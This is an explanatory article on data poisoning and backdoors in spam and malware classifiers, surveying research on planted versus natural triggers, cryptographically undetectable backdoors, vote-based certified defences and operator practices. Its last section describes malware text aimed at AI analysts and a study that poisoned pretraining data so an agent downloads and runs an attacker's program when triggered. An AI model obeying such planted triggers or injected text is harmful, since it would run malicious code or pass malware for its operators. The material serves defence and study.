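A company that retrains its classifier would like to know which of the new associations an attacker planted. In the garden club's mail, the filter cannot distinguish the treasurer's closing line from the made-up seed society's name, because both phrases appear in many ham messages and in no spam.

### Telling a planted pattern from a natural one

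Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this problem has no general solution, because a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack cannot tell a trigger from any other feature. They pasted pictures of hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on the result were more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Cats in hats are rare but plausible, so a program that removed them as poison would probably remove other rare, legitimate pictures too. An attacker may not even need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can be enough to make ordinary ImageNet classifiers label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have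 natural counterparts.

These demonstrations with images suggest that every defence rests on an assumption that an attacker can try to break, though they don't prove that every defence fails. Spectral signatures and clustering assume that poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones, which was untrue of the common combinations that Severi and colleagues planted in malware data. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Other methods assume that poison doesn't help a classifier with clean examples, but correctly labelled poison can.

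Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g(k)* be a classifier's average score on examples with some feature when *k* of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such example:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

To estimate this, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. They then looked for the group of examples that most strongly reinforced one another, removed the top tenth and trained again. In one test where the poisoned pictures were correctly labelled, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 42% to 85%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 87% to 85%.

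This would probably work less well on malware. Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption on the grounds that a classifier trained without poison should do badly on the attacker's triggered examples, so the poison must make a large difference. But in Tian and colleagues' work, a network trained without poison already missed about 80% of malware carrying a common combination of 16 features. Poison adds little to the effect of a trigger like that, so the trigger's measured strength could be low.

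A company does have some evidence that the features leave out. For example, the garden club knows its treasurer but has never heard of the seed society, even though the two phrases have the same statistics.

### When the trainer is the attacker

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a stronger result about a different attacker, a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client, like the supplier who backdoored a small business's spam filter. They show that this company can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

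Their simpler method works with any classifier. The trainer adds a component that overrides the verdict when part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature, so a client who tests the classifier will never find an input that triggers the override. But a client who reads the code might notice the extra component.

The other method survives even a full inspection of the classifier and its training data. It applies to a type of classifier called random Fourier features:

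$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$, but the vectors $g_i$ are supposed to be random. The dishonest trainer instead draws them from a distribution that looks random but makes the inner product of each $g_i$ with a secret key very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an input *x* therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and so reverses the verdict. Distinguishing these vectors from random ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers consider infeasible.

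People who upload files to a threat feed can't plant a backdoor this way, because they control only some of the data. The trainer in the proof can use clean data and run the agreed algorithm faithfully, but has to control its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because spectral methods can find it. That reasoning is weaker for malware, where spectral methods missed nearly all the poison made of common combinations. Even so, nobody has proved that an outsider's poison can evade every efficient test. The theorem mainly concerns companies that buy classifiers, not vendors that train their own on public submissions.

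Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the second kind of backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. After they adjusted one parameter, input changes made with the secret key reversed at least 99.8% of verdicts, and six checks, mostly standard statistical tests, showed no difference from a clean classifier. But random changes of the same size also reversed about half the verdicts, so the classifier was already fragile. It had at most 128 input features, and Collins and colleagues don't claim that the cryptographic problem is hard at that size. They also note that the altered input must still be meaningful. A malware author would have to build a working program with exactly the right features.

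*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any training method, provided the trainer then obfuscates the model (rewrites it to conceal how it works).

A client that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring the trainer to prove that it followed the agreed procedure, including in how it chose random numbers. They also suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the classifier's verdicts, which works only if the noise is larger than the trigger. Further training is unreliable as a defense, because they show how to convert any neural network into an equivalent one that ordinary training leaves unchanged.

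*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) explores a similar idea, based on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, with results that wrap round like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, ask the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then ask it to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 60% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer removes almost all the errors. The user doesn't need to know which inputs cause them. Spam and program files are much harder to split into random parts than sums.

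### What a majority vote can guarantee

Training many classifiers on separate data can limit the effect of poison without detecting it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into shares by applying a fixed rule to each example's contents. They train one classifier on each share and let the classifiers vote. Adding an example changes only one share, so it changes at most one vote.

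Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a program, and 700 call it malicious while 300 call it harmless. An attacker has to change 200 votes just to produce a tie, so about 200 inserted files can't change the verdict (199 if a tie counts as harmless). In general, the verdict withstands about

$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

insertions or deletions, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the two verdicts. This is true whatever the inserted files contain and whatever labels they have.

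The 6,000 files that Severi and colleagues used, 1% of EMBER, could reach all 1,000 shares, with six in each. The attack might still fail, but the guarantee would no longer apply, because even a unanimous vote of 1,000 classifiers guarantees protection against only about 500 files. Guaranteed protection against 6,000 would take at least 12,000 shares, each with 50 files. To guarantee protection against 1% poison, a company can put no more than 50 examples on average in each share, however large its collection.

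Classifiers trained on small shares of the data are inaccurate. Levine and Feizi measured the loss of accuracy on three image collections. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct, guaranteed verdict.

| Images | Training examples | Shares | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
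| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | – |

Voting works well for digits. With 3,000 shares, each classifier learned from about 20 images and was right only half the time, but together they were right 93% of the time. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was only 70% even with 50 shares, compared with about 87% for Khaddaj and colleagues' undefended networks, which had a different design. Malware probably resembles the photographs more than the digits, since unusual goodware may appear only a few times in the training data, and an antivirus vendor couldn't accept a loss anywhere near 17 points.

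A second version of the method loses less accuracy. It lets every classifier learn from all the images but only from its own share of the labels. With 250 shares, it got 90% of CIFAR-10 right and withstood 124 changed labels. However, it assumes that the attacker can change labels but can't add examples, which isn't true when anyone can upload a file.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several classifiers, chosen in a planned pattern. There may be little room for further improvement. Wang and colleagues show that, if their Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the classifiers need as few training examples as possible.

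*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also doesn't cover natural backdoors, which are triggers that work without any poisoning. If most of the 1,000 classifiers have learned from past goodware to treat text from a popular game as a sign that a file is safe, as Cylance's product apparently did, they will wrongly pass malware containing that text. The guarantee only ensures that a few hundred poisoned files can't change the result of the vote, even when that result is wrong.

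### What operators can do

A limit on the number of poisoned files helps only if a company can keep an attacker below that limit. NIST recommends access controls, data checks, and records of where the data came from and whether anyone has altered it. NIST also calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and notes that most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers.

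Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 published backdoor defences and found that researchers had tested more than 73% of them on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Few studies tested against clean-label attacks or an attacker who knew about the defence, and hardly any reported the defence's time or memory use. A security company therefore has little direct evidence to rely on, and the practices below vary in how well they have been tested.

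A company can test each new classifier on reference data that its own staff have vetted, which is a good way to detect broad damage. NIST expects availability attacks to show up in ordinary measures such as precision and recall, and the dictionary attack on SpamBayes certainly would have. This test reveals a backdoor only if the reference data happens to contain the trigger.

Records of where training examples came from can help mainly after someone has discovered a backdoor. NIST describes poison forensics, which starts from an attack on the deployed classifier and traces it back to the responsible training examples. If the company running the classifier knows who supplied those examples, it can check everything else from the same source. The benefit is hard to measure because public datasets such as EMBER don't record who uploaded each file.

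The best evidence for delayed training comes from Joyce and colleagues' collection, in which thousands of malicious files had no detections at first. The delay may do little harm, since their detector lost little performance over the next 12 weeks, except on new malware families. But waiting doesn't help against clean-label poison, and it is less practical for mail filters, which have to respond quickly to new spam campaigns.

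Limiting how many files each contributor may supply fits well with voting, because an attacker then needs more accounts to insert more files. If each account may supply ten files, an attacker needs 20 accounts to insert 200 files and 600 accounts to insert 6,000. That would stop a casual attacker, but not one with hijacked accounts on the scale that Ramachandran and colleagues found. The system would also have to exempt security companies that legitimately share large numbers of files.

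Researchers have tested layered detection against evasion but less often against poisoning. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) combines a neural network that reads raw bytes, a random forest that uses EMBER's features and a program that measures similarity to known files. When at least two had to agree, they caught 94.4% of unaltered malware and wrongly flagged 0.99% of harmless software. With malware altered to evade the random forest, they caught over 92%, but the false alarm rate was up to 21%. The vote works as long as an alteration evades only one detector. Poisoned samples in a shared threat feed could affect several detectors at once, so they need different training data as well as different designs.

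Human reviewers catch some attacks that classifiers cannot identify with confidence. NIST cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, the researchers found 100 pages that attackers had disguised, mostly with simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images. But a successful backdoor makes the classifier classify malware as safe with high confidence, so the malware may never reach an analyst. Correct labelling also doesn't stop clean-label poisoning, and analysts can check only a tiny part of a large feed.

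Together, these practices would make poisoning harder to carry out and easier to clean up. They do little about natural backdoors, which have no bad contributor to find. To look for those, a vendor has to attack its own classifier. For instance, it could add text from common goodware to known malware before each release, as Skylight did when it attacked Cylance's product from outside.

### Language models as malware analysts

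Security companies increasingly pass text from suspicious files to a language model for a verdict. Fetterman (2026) reports in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* that malware authors now write text aimed at these AI analysts. That is evasion, but attackers can also plant a backdoor in a language model, because it first learns from huge amounts of text that strangers have put on the web.

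In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it encountered the trigger. The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% were poisoned, then trained each model further on clean data to follow instructions and use a command line.

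The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing. Each document stated as fact that the trigger called for a certain command. When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command for 92.7% of test requests. Poison written as sample conversations achieved only 3.2%. The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and the poisoned models did about as well as they did on ordinary tasks.

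The 92.7% is the share of requests for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. The success rate on a single try could be as low as 8%. Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker would get many tries, because a deployed agent meets the trigger repeatedly. The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents at the 0.1% rate, based on their figure of 2,500 documents for 0.0005%. With only 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run.

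This study did not test the agent on malware analysis. The most relevant result for that job may be the one for a rare string placed in material attached to an unrelated task. A malware author can put any text into a file that an AI analyst will read, so the trigger does not need to occur naturally. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the rare string worked on 10.5% of requests over 32 tries.

Filtering out the poison would be difficult, because it reads like normal documentation and makes up little of the training text. Hu and colleagues therefore favour controlling what the agent does, by running it in a sandbox, giving it few permissions and asking a person to approve risky commands. These controls would suit an agent that handles malware, since it should run in a sandbox anyway. They wouldn't help against a backdoor that made the model call a malicious file harmless, because a wrong verdict involves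 no suspicious command to block. Hu and colleagues did not test that kind of backdoor.
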